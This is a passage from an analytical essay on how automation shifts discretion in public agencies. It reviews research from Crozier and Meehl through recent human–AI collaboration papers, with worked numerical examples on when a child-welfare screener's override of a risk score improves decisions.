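The French sociologist Michel Crozier studied organisations that tried to write a rule for everything. Pääkkönen and colleagues retell his best-known case, from a 1964 book, about the factories of a French state-owned industrial monopoly. Strict rules governed nearly all the work, but the machines sometimes broke down unpredictably. Only the maintenance workers knew how to fix them, and no rule could prescribe the repairs. As long as these workers appeared to follow the regulations, they could decide how and when to fix a machine, which gave them considerable power over the rest of the factory.

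Crozier concluded that strict rules move discretion to whoever controls the remaining uncertainty. The managers could not remove the maintenance workers' power by tightening the rules, because the rules did not cover what made those workers indispensable. Crozier also described a Parisian clerical agency that enforced its rules more strictly whenever it had too much work. He called this a vicious circle, because the stricter enforcement lowered morale, which made the next crisis worse.

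The maintenance workers had expertise, and a manager who overruled them would probably have damaged the machines. But their control over repairs would also have let them delay one to win a dispute. Someone who controls an uncertain step in a process has power whether or not they use it to serve the organisation's purpose.

### From the street to the screen to the system

Computers seemed to offer the control over officials' discretion that rulebooks had failed to provide. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced what happened when two Dutch agencies adopted computers.

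Officials at one student grant agency used to know many of the applicants, and sometimes called them to ask how they were doing. If a student's parents kept a small shop and had no proper accounts, officials used their judgment to estimate the parents' income. They also gave a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

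The agency began to automate its work in the mid-1960s. At first the computers only stored information and printed letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, because a standard letter requires standard types of decision, which require a standard assessment and a fixed list of facts. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for decisions, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms, and the computer calculated the grant and printed the decision. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter the data themselves, and the system drew on other agencies' records, such as incomes from the tax authorities.

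The other agency collected traffic fines. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Then the government introduced fixed penalties. Cameras photographed number plates, and a computer sent out the fines. Neither the law nor the new agency had a way to take a missing sign into account.

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of bureaucracy by what computers do in them.

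| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of computers | Storing data | Assessing cases | Carrying out and controlling the whole process |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Central staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Officials' discretion under the law | Ample | Little | None |

In some respects the change was an improvement, because decisions no longer depended on an official's opinion about women's sewing or on who the official saw arriving by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson on similar agencies that used expert systems, programs that apply legal rules to the facts of a case. Decisions were legally sounder when a system covered the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it covered only part, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis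 suggest that screen-level bureaucracy may therefore be the worst of the three. This is awkward for defenders of human-in-the-loop decisions, since most of those decisions also combine partial automation with partial human involvement.

Bovens and Zouridis's argument applies to agencies that process huge numbers of similar cases under "if this, then that" laws. A programmer can translate a rule that ties a grant to parents' income much more easily than a law that lists interests for an official to weigh. Child-protection law, which relies on terms such as "substantial risk" and "imminent harm", is harder to program than either of the Dutch examples. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether policing, teaching and nursing would change in the same way.

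Automation also gave discretion to system designers. Those who built the student-grant system had to decide what vague legal terms meant before they could program them. They chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it. A mistake in the program affects every student in the same situation, rather than just one caseworker's clients. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to supervise the designers' choices. They also recommended hardship clauses, legal provisions that let an official depart from a rule when its result would be clearly unjust.

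### Whether discretion disappears, moves or hides

In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens revised the theory after studying newer Dutch systems. In 2014 a computer decided 77 percent of child-benefit applications. Computers also settled about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Civil servants handled the rest. The child-benefit cases they received involved either possible fraud or an international element for which the database had too little information.

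Officials still see some cases with incomplete data, but only those the software flags. A case that looks complete but contains errors is processed without their review unless the citizen complains. Errors can also be hard to correct afterwards, because agencies pass data to one another and some systems cannot delete a mistaken entry, so staff can only attach a note saying it is inaccurate.

The 2020 account also differs on who holds the discretion. The original theory focused on the designers of large systems, but Zouridis and colleagues found that small teams of software engineers now propose incremental changes and have considerable freedom over what to suggest. Data analysts have also gained influence because they look for patterns in the records and help determine, for example, which tax returns to check more closely. Ministers and senior managers still have to approve the changes, so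 formal authority has not shifted. In the long run, Zouridis and colleagues expect discretion over individual decisions to disappear from agencies of this kind.

Other researchers have found that more discretion remains at the front line. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study by Koopmans-van Berlo and de Bruijn (2004) in which technology reduced inspectors' freedom, but the inspectors found strategic ways to protect some of it. Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) concluded from two Dutch cases that officials kept their freedom to interpret rules and that computers concealed it. Personal contact had once let managers, lawyers and policy-makers see how the officials worked, but reports and written instructions had replaced it.

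Part of this disagreement arises because researchers look at different steps in the decision process. A computer can take over the final calculation while a person still decides what data to enter. For example, a benefits officer recording whether a claimant lives with a partner may have to judge an ambiguous relationship, but the form allows only yes or no. Zouridis and colleagues accept that staff in legally complex work can still influence results in this way. Discretion has then moved from the decision to the data, where it is harder to see. Anyone who later trains a model on those records will treat the officer's judgment as a fact.

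Dutch officials have lost nearly all their discretion over routine fines and grants, but they have kept more than the organisation chart suggests where someone has to interpret a situation before a computer can process it. Most of the evidence comes from case studies of a few agencies, so it can't establish how common each outcome is.

### Refining a criterion before or after the decision

Fixed criteria are especially troublesome in novel cases, which differ from those people had in mind when they wrote the rule or trained the model. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, use this problem to explain why some automated decisions seem so senseless. They call an algorithm "street-level" if it deals directly with people and makes decisions about them, as Lipsky's officials do.

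An official who meets a novel case can notice that the usual criterion does not settle it, think about what the criterion is for, and refine it before deciding. A trained model applies its existing criterion, and its developers can refine that criterion only after the decision, often only after someone has told them that the decision was wrong.

Facebook's rules on nudity illustrate the difference. In 2008 mothers protested because the company had taken action against photographs of them breastfeeding. Facebook changed its policy to allow such pictures, but its moderation team then had to decide whether the baby had to be feeding at that moment, and whether a picture still counted as breastfeeding if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. The team discussed the reasons for and against each answer before setting the boundary. When Facebook later used algorithms to detect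 nudity, a model removed several of these kinds of photograph based on its training, with no step for reconsidering the boundary.

One safeguard is for the model to pass uncertain cases to a person. Alkhatib and Bernstein support this but point out that models often classify novel cases with high confidence, so the cases that most need human review may never get it. More data may not help much, because if a combination of traits is rare enough, a data set a hundred times larger might contain only one more example of it.

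The argument shows that officials can refine a criterion in time, but not that they usually do. Facebook's team had an opportunity to debate its policy, but a moderator with a long queue of photographs might put an odd one into the nearest familiar category, as Lipsky's overworked officials did. Moderators working alone might also refine the same rule in different ways, and users would then get different answers to the same question. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that officials have often used their discretion to discriminate, citing insurance guidelines that rated racially integrated neighbourhoods as inherently less safe than white ones.

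They also assume that a model's criterion stays fixed until someone retrains it, which is less obviously true of language models that can reason about a written policy before they answer. They concede that the theory of street-level bureaucracy explains little about what happens when officials and algorithms handle the same case.

### Discretion where uncertainty remains

Pääkkönen and colleagues take up that last problem. They agree that algorithms are inflexible at the moment of decision, but object that algorithms rarely work alone. People enter the data, maintain the software, interpret the output and find ways around it. Following Crozier, they argue that automation moves discretion to the points where uncertainty persists. They distinguish uncertainty, where nobody can attach a probability to an event, from risk, where someone can, such as a 14 percent chance of foster care. An agency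 can use an algorithm to turn some uncertainty into risk, but someone has to use judgment about the rest.

They support this with three cases from other researchers' work. In the US criminal courts Angèle Christin studied, the uncertainty was about what a risk score meant. Courts had no tradition of treating an algorithm's output as evidence, and judges had the standing to say how much it should count. Some ignored the scores, manipulated them or criticised them openly.

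Virginia Eubanks described a system in Los Angeles that ranked homeless people by need, using their answers to a standard survey, and then matched them with available housing. Its designers intended both steps to be automatic. But the data were uncertain because the workers who conducted the survey disagreed about how to record the answers. Staff at different agencies judged the same applicants differently, partly because of the applicants' attitudes and partly because of their own ideas about how the system should work. The staff therefore had power over a step that the software depended on but could not perform.

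The third case is online piecework on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Software accepts or rejects the work, and workers can't appeal to a supervisor who might recognise an unusual but correct answer. The platform has removed the supervisor's discretion, but somebody still has to work out what a vague task requires. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri found that workers do this themselves, exchanging advice through private channels about which answers will pass and which clients are reliable.

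If Pääkkönen and colleagues are right, an agency that looks only at the algorithm may misdiagnose its mistakes. Suppose a homeless woman gets a low ranking because a worker disliked her manner and recorded her answers unsympathetically. If she appeals, a reviewer who checks only whether the software ranked her correctly given those answers will find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to ask how the answers got into the system.

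Their account is better at showing where discretion lies than at judging how well it is used. All three cases reinterpret existing fieldwork, and none compares the decisions with a standard of accuracy. Crozier's maintenance workers had power because they understood the machines, whereas the survey workers in Los Angeles had it because they filled in the form, which gave them no special insight into who most needed a home. To justify letting an official depart from a score, an agency would need to know that the official has useful private information, which control over an uncertain step does not establish.

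### Discretion, bureaucracy and algorithms in one agency

The organisation around an official also affects what they can do with a score. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) combines three aspects each of the official, the organisation and the algorithm.

| Element | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Human discretion | Professional expertise, value judgments, and the rules of thumb people use to decide |
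| Bureaucratic processes | Resources and constraints, administration and training, laws and policies |
| Algorithmic decision-making | Relevant data, the type of decision support, and the degree of uncertainty |

A change in one element can alter the others. For example, a law may restrict which data developers can use, and a caseworker with little training or confidence may let a recommendation replace their own judgment.

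The researchers applied the framework to a child-welfare agency in the midwestern United States that served about 900 families and 1,300 children. Over eight months in 2019 and 2020, one of them observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff members. The agency used four tools for tasks including assessing children's mental health, judging the risk of sex trafficking and calculating payments to foster parents.

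Every interviewee discussed the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment, or CANS. Its designers intended it mainly as a way for people to communicate about a child's needs and plan services. Staff complete it within 30 days of a child's arrival or move to a new placement, and again every six months. Twelve of the 20 interviewees said the first assessment was the most useful, because it gave them a baseline for the child's mental health and the level of care the child required. But the agency had also begun to use CANS for other decisions, and half of the interviewees said it recommended a level of foster care.

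Sixteen of the 20 said that CANS had a negative effect on their professional expertise, and 15 said that it reduced their ability to make flexible value judgments about what would be good for a child. Sixteen also said that CANS now settled several questions about the children in their care that they used to decide themselves. These are the views of staff at one agency, who may overvalue their own discretion. The study did not test whether children did better or worse when caseworkers had more freedom.

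A tool can restrict discretion without becoming any more sophisticated. CANS began as an aid to conversation among people who knew a child, but the agency began basing other decisions on its results. Saxena and colleagues conclude that algorithms can support officials' judgment if the agency's own procedures support it too. A caseworker who thinks that CANS has misjudged a child needs time to explain why, a supervisor with authority to act on the explanation, and placement rules that allow a different answer.

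## The argument from incomplete data to human discretion

A caseworker who wants to depart from CANS, or from a risk score, needs a reason to think that doing so will improve the decision. The usual reason is that the data are incomplete. The full argument has five premises.

1. The score leaves out facts that bear on the decision.
2. The official can learn some of those facts.
3. The official can tell when they matter and can weigh them soundly.
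4. The gain from doing so exceeds the errors that discretion adds in other cases.
5. No other remedy does better.

The conclusion is that the official should be free to depart from the score.

Defenders of discretion often argue from a single striking case. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells one from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. The story supports the first two premises. It does not show how many officials would have looked, how often officials who do look make things worse, or whether a better background check would have helped her sooner.

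### Missing facts and the official's access to them

Scores do leave things out, but a missing fact would improve a prediction only if it added information that the recorded facts don't already provide. For example, if most parents with a drug problem also have jail stays and earlier reports on file, a score with no field for drug use will still reflect much of the danger.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl described several relevant studies in his 1954 book, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts at length. In one, Sarbin followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades with an equation that used only high-school rank and an aptitude-test score. Counsellors had the same two numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, but predicted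 no better. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the dean's office made predictions from students' school rank, examination scores, letters of recommendation and reasons for coming. An equation that used only the rank and scores predicted better than two of the three.

However, how much a missing fact adds depends on the decision. An interview adds little to a prediction of a student's future grades, because past grades already predict them well. A teacher's report of a mark on a child's arm can add more, because the family's history is a much poorer guide to what the teacher has just seen.

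Officials have incomplete information too, since they hear only the caller's version. This limits the second premise without refuting it, because the argument requires only that officials learn some of the missing facts. They can also ask questions that are not on a form. A screener who hears that a child was home alone can ask for how long, and whether a neighbour was looking in.

### The broken-leg case

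*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) discusses the best-known example in favour of discretion, which also comes from Meehl. Suppose a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will lower the prediction to almost zero, although the table has no entry for broken legs.

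The example is persuasive because the fact is unusual. The leg is plainly broken, everyone understands why that keeps a man at home, and the effect outweighs anything in the table. Broken legs are also too rare for the table to have counted them. At a child-protection hotline, a comparable fact might be that the violent partner who accounts for most of a family's record is now in prison. A screener's impression that the mother sounded evasive is much weaker evidence. The screener may have misjudged her tone, evasive parents may be no more dangerous than frightened ones, and even if they are, nobody knows how much to change the score.

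Meehl warned that people see "broken legs", unusual features that a formula misses, too often. He accepted that clinicians can notice such features. But when a clinician insists that a patient is different, he wrote, the rational response is to study how often the clinician has been right when saying so. If that record is worse than the formula's, "we would be well advised to ignore him."

Officials who notice the right facts may still combine them badly. In another study from Meehl's book, skilled readers of case files rated fairly complex features of clients' initial interviews. A crude formula that combined these ratings correlated at 0.52 with the clients' progress in a fresh sample of 47 cases. When three of the readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another.

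This is a serious problem when an official relies on a general impression made up of many small facts, but less so when a single fact is decisive. An official who knows that the violent partner is in prison, for example, has little to weigh.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Meehl asked more broadly whether experts or statistical rules predict better when both have the same data and only a few outcomes are possible. He called a prediction clinical if an expert combined the information in their head, and statistical if someone calculated it from past frequencies. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient.

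The earliest study Meehl found dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined 1,000 parole cases in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended. Of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but they could call a case doubtful instead of predicting an outcome. When they predicted failure, one was right 30 percent of the time and the other 51 percent. Burgess's count was right 69 percent of the time according to Meehl and 51 percent according to Recht, so in both accounts it did at least as well as the better psychiatrist.

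Meehl found between 16 and 20 such comparisons, depending on which he counted as relevant, and the statistical predictions were about as good as the human ones or better in all but one. Some comparisons were unfair. Some researchers tested an equation on the same cases they had used to set its weights, which makes it look more accurate than it is, while others chose the weights by judgment, which puts the equation at a disadvantage. Nearly all the studies concerned success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from severe mental illness. In 1954 Meehl thought it was too early to generalise broadly.

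Later, broader reviews found that clinicians and mechanical methods, meaning any fixed procedure, often performed about equally well, but that clinicians were rarely clearly better. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared the two approaches on 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, the two approaches were within about five points of each other in 48 percent, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6 percent. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 predictions and found that 52 percent favoured statistical methods and 10 percent favoured clinicians.

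Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. Take all the cases with the same record, and let *q* be the share of them in which the outcome occurs. A forecaster gives each of these cases a probability *p*. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between *p* and what happened, where 1 means that the outcome occurred and 0 that it did not. The average penalty is

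$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Anyone who has only the record cannot avoid the first term on the right. The second term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best prediction is the group's rate, which past cases show as long as the future resembles the past. Suppose the true rate is 40 percent, and an official predicts 30 percent for one family and 50 percent for another with an identical record. The predictions are right on average, but their inconsistency adds 0.01 to the penalty in each case.

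The derivation does not cover an official with private information, because it requires the same prediction for everyone with the same record. A broken leg divides Glotz's Fridays into two groups with different rates, and someone who knows which group this Friday belongs to can predict better than the table. Defenders of discretion can therefore say that Meehl asked a different question from theirs. This reply accounts for only part of the evidence, since the counsellors at Minnesota and the deans at Harvard had extra information and gained nothing measurable from it. However, most of that information was routine material collected on every student, and one student with the equivalent of a broken leg would barely change an average over 100 or 162 students.

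### Errors that discretion adds

An official who is right about every broken leg can still do worse than the table. Suppose Glotz breaks a leg on one Friday in a hundred and goes to the cinema on 90 percent of the others. The official avoids a penalty of 0.81 by predicting zero on the Friday of the broken leg. But if the official also moves the prediction up or down by ten points on each of the 99 ordinary Fridays, for no good reason, the added penalties total 0.99.

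In a study by Melton, also in Meehl's book, fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students after interviewing each for 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven of the counsellors were less accurate than an equation based on two numbers, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly so. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, their situation was closer to that of an official with a score. They still tended to do worse than the equation alone, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. The study shows that seeing a good prediction doesn't guarantee that people will improve on it, but it is weak evidence about experienced officials in other fields because the counsellors were graduate students forecasting grades.

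Melton's counsellors also differed significantly in their average error. In a public agency, such differences mean that a family's treatment depends partly on who is on duty. Prejudice makes this worse, because officials also respond to unrecorded facts such as accent, manner and skin colour. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite evidence that women ask for exceptions less often than men, so even an official who grants every reasonable request may favour men.

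These objections would be stronger if the scores were perfect. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists algorithms in policing, education and welfare with high error rates, and many that are biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes. Scores also go out of date. According to Recht, medical risk assessments can stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Whether discretion adds more errors than it removes therefore depends on the particular score and officials, and an agency can't settle the question by pointing to Meehl or to Catherine Taylor.

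### Remedies other than discretion

Even if officials improve on the score, the agency might do better still by adding the missing fact to the data, retraining the model or writing a rule for the cases that the score handles badly. If officials keep citing the same fact to justify their overrides, the agency can create a field for it. Computers can also use a growing range of facts, as Recht notes, now that language models can process detailed health records.

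According to *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021), the cases where human discretion should increase include complex decisions in which relevant facts are unstructured or impossible to list in advance, past data lack those facts, it is unclear which law applies, or someone has to balance competing rights and interests. Better software may be able to process much of the unstructured text, but nobody can create a field for a fact they have not thought of, and uncertainty about which law applies is not a gap in the data.

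### Three test cases

Suppose a neighbour reports that the children of a family with a long record and a score of 19 go to school in dirty shoes. The Colorado trainers taught teams to screen out reports like this one because the allegation does not meet the legal definition of neglect. The override is therefore based on the legal standard rather than on a better forecast. The family may still be as risky as the score indicates, because a trivial complaint does not improve a bad history. The supervisor has good grounds to screen out the report, but not to conclude that the children are safe.

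Suppose a nurse reports that an infant with no record and a score of 2 has a fracture the parents cannot explain. The score is low mainly because the agency has little information about the family, and the nurse's report is specific, credible and closely connected to serious harm. The team should clearly investigate, and the only premise in doubt is that no other remedy does better than discretion. The agency could require an investigation of every unexplained fracture in an infant, whatever the score, much as Colorado law does for clear allegations of sexual abuse. Such a rule would protect the child even if the team were tired or sceptical. Discretion is still necessary for grave reports of a kind that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

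In the last case, a family scores 4 and the report is mild, but an experienced screener has a bad feeling about the call and can't say why. The feeling may come from a pause or a phrase that the screener has heard before in serious cases. It may also come from the caller's accent or the family's address. Neither the screener nor a supervisor can tell which, so they can't check whether any fact is missing.

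The agency could apply Meehl's test by asking screeners to write down their hunches before anyone knows the outcome, then counting how many were right. This would be slow for any one screener, and the agency would seldom learn what happened to families it screened out. Until the agency has that count, a hunch is a good reason to ask the caller another question or open another file, which may turn up a fact the screener can name, but a poor reason to send an investigator. A missed case can be fatal, unlike a needless visit, but this is an argument for a lower threshold for every family, including those that don't give the screener a bad feeling.

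### Departing from a score and ignoring it

Where the five premises hold, they justify giving officials authority to depart from the score in some cases, which is weaker than authority to ignore it. An official departs from the score because of a fact it lacks, and still has to combine that fact with everything the score contains. A person who never looks at Glotz's table misses the 90 percent figure on all the Fridays when Glotz's leg is fine.

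Melton found that counsellors who were poor predictors did as well as the good ones once they could use the statistical table. Huq describes the opposite change in Flint, Michigan, which gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

An agency can also limit the authority it grants. It might let a team investigate any low-scoring family because of a grave allegation, but require a second opinion before the team decides not to investigate a high-scoring one, since investigating a family is more likely to expose a mistake than leaving it alone. Reserving discretion for the officials with the best judgment would be harder. Meehl pointed out that the best clinician in a study may just have been the luckiest, and that researchers would have to follow clinicians over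 time to find out.

### Reasons for discretion that do not depend on accuracy

Some people would want an official to decide even if the score predicted better, perhaps because they hold that each person has a claim to individual consideration. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that the growing use of predictive algorithms in judicial decisions is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because the algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations.

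The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar complaint in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes. Allport argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because his chances depend on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection ten years later. If every patient were unique, he wrote, doctors would have no basis for choosing a treatment either, since they choose by what they have seen happen before, perhaps in only two or three patients. An official who considers the individual also generalises, usually from fewer cases than the model uses and with less careful counting.

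Hill's answer does not rule out the more modest claim that people can reasonably want someone to hear their explanation and check whether a generalisation fits them, whether or not this makes decisions more accurate overall. Binns sees a difficulty with this claim too, because officials may apply their judgment unevenly, so that some people receive individual justice and others do not. Huq finds that neither individual treatment nor the interest in taking part and hearing reasons supports a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In the usual statistical sense, predictions are well calibrated if outcomes occur about as often as predicted, so that about 30 percent of the people with a predicted risk of 30 percent go on to have the outcome. Calibration in this sense would protect people from a badly made score, but it would not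 ensure that anyone heard their explanation.

Another reason to keep an official in charge is that someone should have to answer for the decision. If the state takes a child into foster care, the parents should be able to ask a person why, and that person should have to reply. Mitrou and colleagues hold that humans always remain accountable for government decisions, however automated, and so need enough authority to control the system. Green objects that policies requiring human oversight let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for an algorithm's harms onto the staff who operate it, although most research suggests that those staff can't reliably oversee it. An agency could, for example, blame a screener who had two minutes for each report and couldn't see why a score was high.

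Answerability doesn't strictly require discretion. An official can explain and defend a decision that a rule dictated, and the head of an agency can answer for having chosen the tool. But an agency that names an official as responsible for a decision owes that official the power and time to change it.

The remaining argument is that public policies have conflicting goals, and someone has to choose between them in each case. An agency with a complete record of every family would still have to decide how much danger to a child justifies breaking up a home. Tschiatschek and colleagues object that officials may substitute private values for public ones. In their model, a ministry or other strategic decision-maker selects an algorithm that serves its chosen goals, and officials may then change the algorithm's recommendations. If nothing limits those changes, the ministry has no control over which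 goals the system serves. In an experiment on a standard machine-learning data set, the official's choices significantly affected the results even when the official could change only a limited number of recommendations.

Even perfect predictions would not remove this difficulty. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine an employment officer who knows exactly who would find work after a training course. The officer might give places to the people who would raise the employment rate most, unaware that the ministry also wanted to encourage particular groups to improve their qualifications. Officers in different regions could each make sensible choices and still defeat a national goal because nobody coordinated them.

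The objection is strongest where the ministry has settled its priorities and can tell officials what they are, but often it hasn't. A child-protection agency may have to keep families together and keep children safe without being told how to weigh one against the other, so a supervisor who strikes a balance isn't overriding an existing public decision. That doesn't show that the supervisor is the right person to decide. Two supervisors who agree on every fact about a family, and on the risk to the child, can reach opposite decisions because one of them cares more about keeping the family together.

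## When an official's knowledge justifies an override

When a supervisor overrides a score because of something a caller said, the agency can work out whether that fact is strong enough to change the decision. But more facts will not settle a disagreement that arises because two supervisors care about different things.

### The information condition

An official adds information only if their judgment still predicts the outcome among cases with the same recorded features. Let *J* be the official's judgment, such as "this child is in danger", and let *X* again be the recorded features and *Y* the true outcome. The official adds nothing if, whatever the record and the judgment,

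$$P(Y=1 \mid X, J) = P(Y=1 \mid X)$$

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) treats this equation as a hypothesis that data can refute. The equation holds when officials have no private information, and also when they respond to something irrelevant. As an example of the latter, the paper cites Eren and Mocan's 2018 finding that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. Football results aren't in a defendant's record, but they don't help predict what the defendant will do.

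An official can be less accurate than the algorithm and still add information. Suppose the danger to a child is the sum of two numbers, each of which may be positive or negative. The algorithm calculates the first exactly from the record but ignores the second, which only the official can observe. The official notices only whether each number is positive or negative, and makes some random errors. The official's predictions can be much worse than the algorithm's because they discard most of what the record contains. But they also help show whether the second number is positive, which no algorithm could learn from the record. An agency that compares only accuracy, as in the contests Meehl collected, might dismiss an official whose judgment could have improved the algorithm's score.

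### One fact in 1,000 reports

Suppose that 1,000 hotline reports have identical records and an accurately predicted risk of 10 percent. If the agency does nothing, 100 of the children will come to serious harm. Some callers mention a fact that has no field in the record, for instance that a violent former partner has moved back in. Callers mention this fact for 60 of the 100 children who will be harmed and for 90 of the other 900.

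| | Harm | No harm | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact present | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Fact absent | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| All reports | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Suppose also that the agency investigates when the risk is at least 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent, investigators make four needless visits for each child they find in danger, so this threshold means that the agency considers one missed child as bad as four needless visits. A team that follows the score screens out all 1,000 reports and misses 100 children, which is as bad as 400 needless visits. A team that overrides the score whenever the fact is present finds 60 of the children and makes 90 needless visits. It still misses 40 children, so its errors are as bad as 4 × 40 + 90, or 250, needless visits, and the override is justified.

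Whether the same fact justifies an override in another case depends on that case's score. The fact is six times as common in harmful cases (60 percent) as in the others (10 percent), so it multiplies the odds of harm by six. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, which the fact raises to 6 to 9, or 40 percent. A risk of 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98, which the fact raises to 12 to 98, or about 11 percent. That is still below the threshold, so the team should screen out the report even though the fact is true and important. With these numbers, the fact justifies an investigation only if the predicted risk is already at least 4 percent.

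The absence of the fact also changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. This would lower a predicted risk of 30 percent to 16 percent and justify screening the report out. The team would first have to ask about the former partner, because a caller who doesn't mention him may not know.

The number six is the weak point in practice, because nobody has counted how often an unrecorded fact appears in harmful and harmless cases. Officials have to estimate it from experience. If the fact were only twice as common in the harmful cases, rather than six times, it would raise the risk from 10 percent to 18 percent, and the override would be a mistake. A rough estimate is good enough only when the fact is as decisive as Professor Glotz's broken leg.

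### Counting the same fact twice

An override can also go wrong because the score already reflects the fact that prompted it. Suppose a violent partner's return is usually followed by police calls and reports that are already in the record. Across the whole county, the partner's return might be six times as common in harmful cases as in others. But among the 1,000 families with identical records, it might be equally common in both, occurring in 15 of the 100 harmful cases and 135 of the 900 others. Of the 150 families where the partner returned, 15 are then harmful cases, or 10 percent, which is the risk the score indicated.

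A team that doesn't realise this will multiply the odds by six again and believe the risk is 40 percent. It will investigate 150 families, as before, but find only 15 children in danger and make 135 needless visits. The total loss is 4 × 85 + 135, or 475, which is worse than following the score.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why it matters whether two sources are independent. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 percent of the people who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5 percent, but two flags based on separate evidence raise it to 83 percent. If both flags were based only on the same test result, the chance would stay at 6.5 percent.

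Amin and colleagues use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating sources as independent when they share evidence. In their mathematical model, a person has some information about a case and then sees an AI system's prediction. The overlap is the share of the system's information that the person already has. Seeing the prediction never makes decisions worse if the person correctly allows for the overlap. A person who ignores it always benefits when the overlap is below one half, but when it is above one half, a weak system makes their decisions worse.

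Suppose an official's own information halves their expected squared error from 1 to 0.5, and the system has half as much information as the official. If the overlap is 20 percent, an official who ignores it reduces the error to 0.43 by using the prediction. If the overlap is 80 percent, the error rises to 0.53, so the official would have done better without the prediction. An official who allowed for the 80 percent overlap would reach 0.49, slightly better than without the prediction. A more capable system would not necessarily solve the problem, because at 80 percent overlap the prediction helps an official who ignores the overlap only once the system has more information than the official, and by then the system would do better alone.

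Amin and colleagues' model suggests that hotline teams should be careful with information the score already reflects, although the study did not measure this overlap in any real agency. A team that reads about six earlier reports and then sees a score of 19 may think it has two reasons for concern, but the score is high partly because of those reports. The new allegation is safer to weigh alongside the score because the tool never receives it, unless the caller is mostly repeating old history. A team that can't see what went into the score, as in Colorado, has to guess whether its information has already been counted.

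### Getting the fact wrong

Now suppose that the score doesn't reflect the fact, which really is six times as common in harmful cases, but the team is right about whether it is present only 80 percent of the time. The team will think the fact is present in 56 of the 100 harmful cases (48 of the 60 where it is and 8 of the 40 where it isn't) and in 234 of the 900 other cases. When the team believes the fact is present, the risk is therefore 56 out of 290, or 19 percent. This is just below the threshold, so the team should follow the score here.

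This happens because most families don't have the violent partner at home. The team is wrong about 20 percent of the 850 reports where the partner is not at home, so it wrongly believes the partner is there in 170 cases, more than the 120 where it believes so correctly. If the team were right 90 percent of the time, the risk would be 26 percent and the override would be justified again.

Even at 80 percent, the team's belief meets the information condition, because the risk is 19 percent when the team believes the fact is present and 6 percent when it doesn't, although the records are identical. However, this information is not enough to change the decision at this threshold.

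True facts can also mislead a team if someone else, such as a caller with a grievance, chose which ones to share. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) shows that extra facts can make decisions worse when people don't consider how those facts were selected.

### A test for expertise

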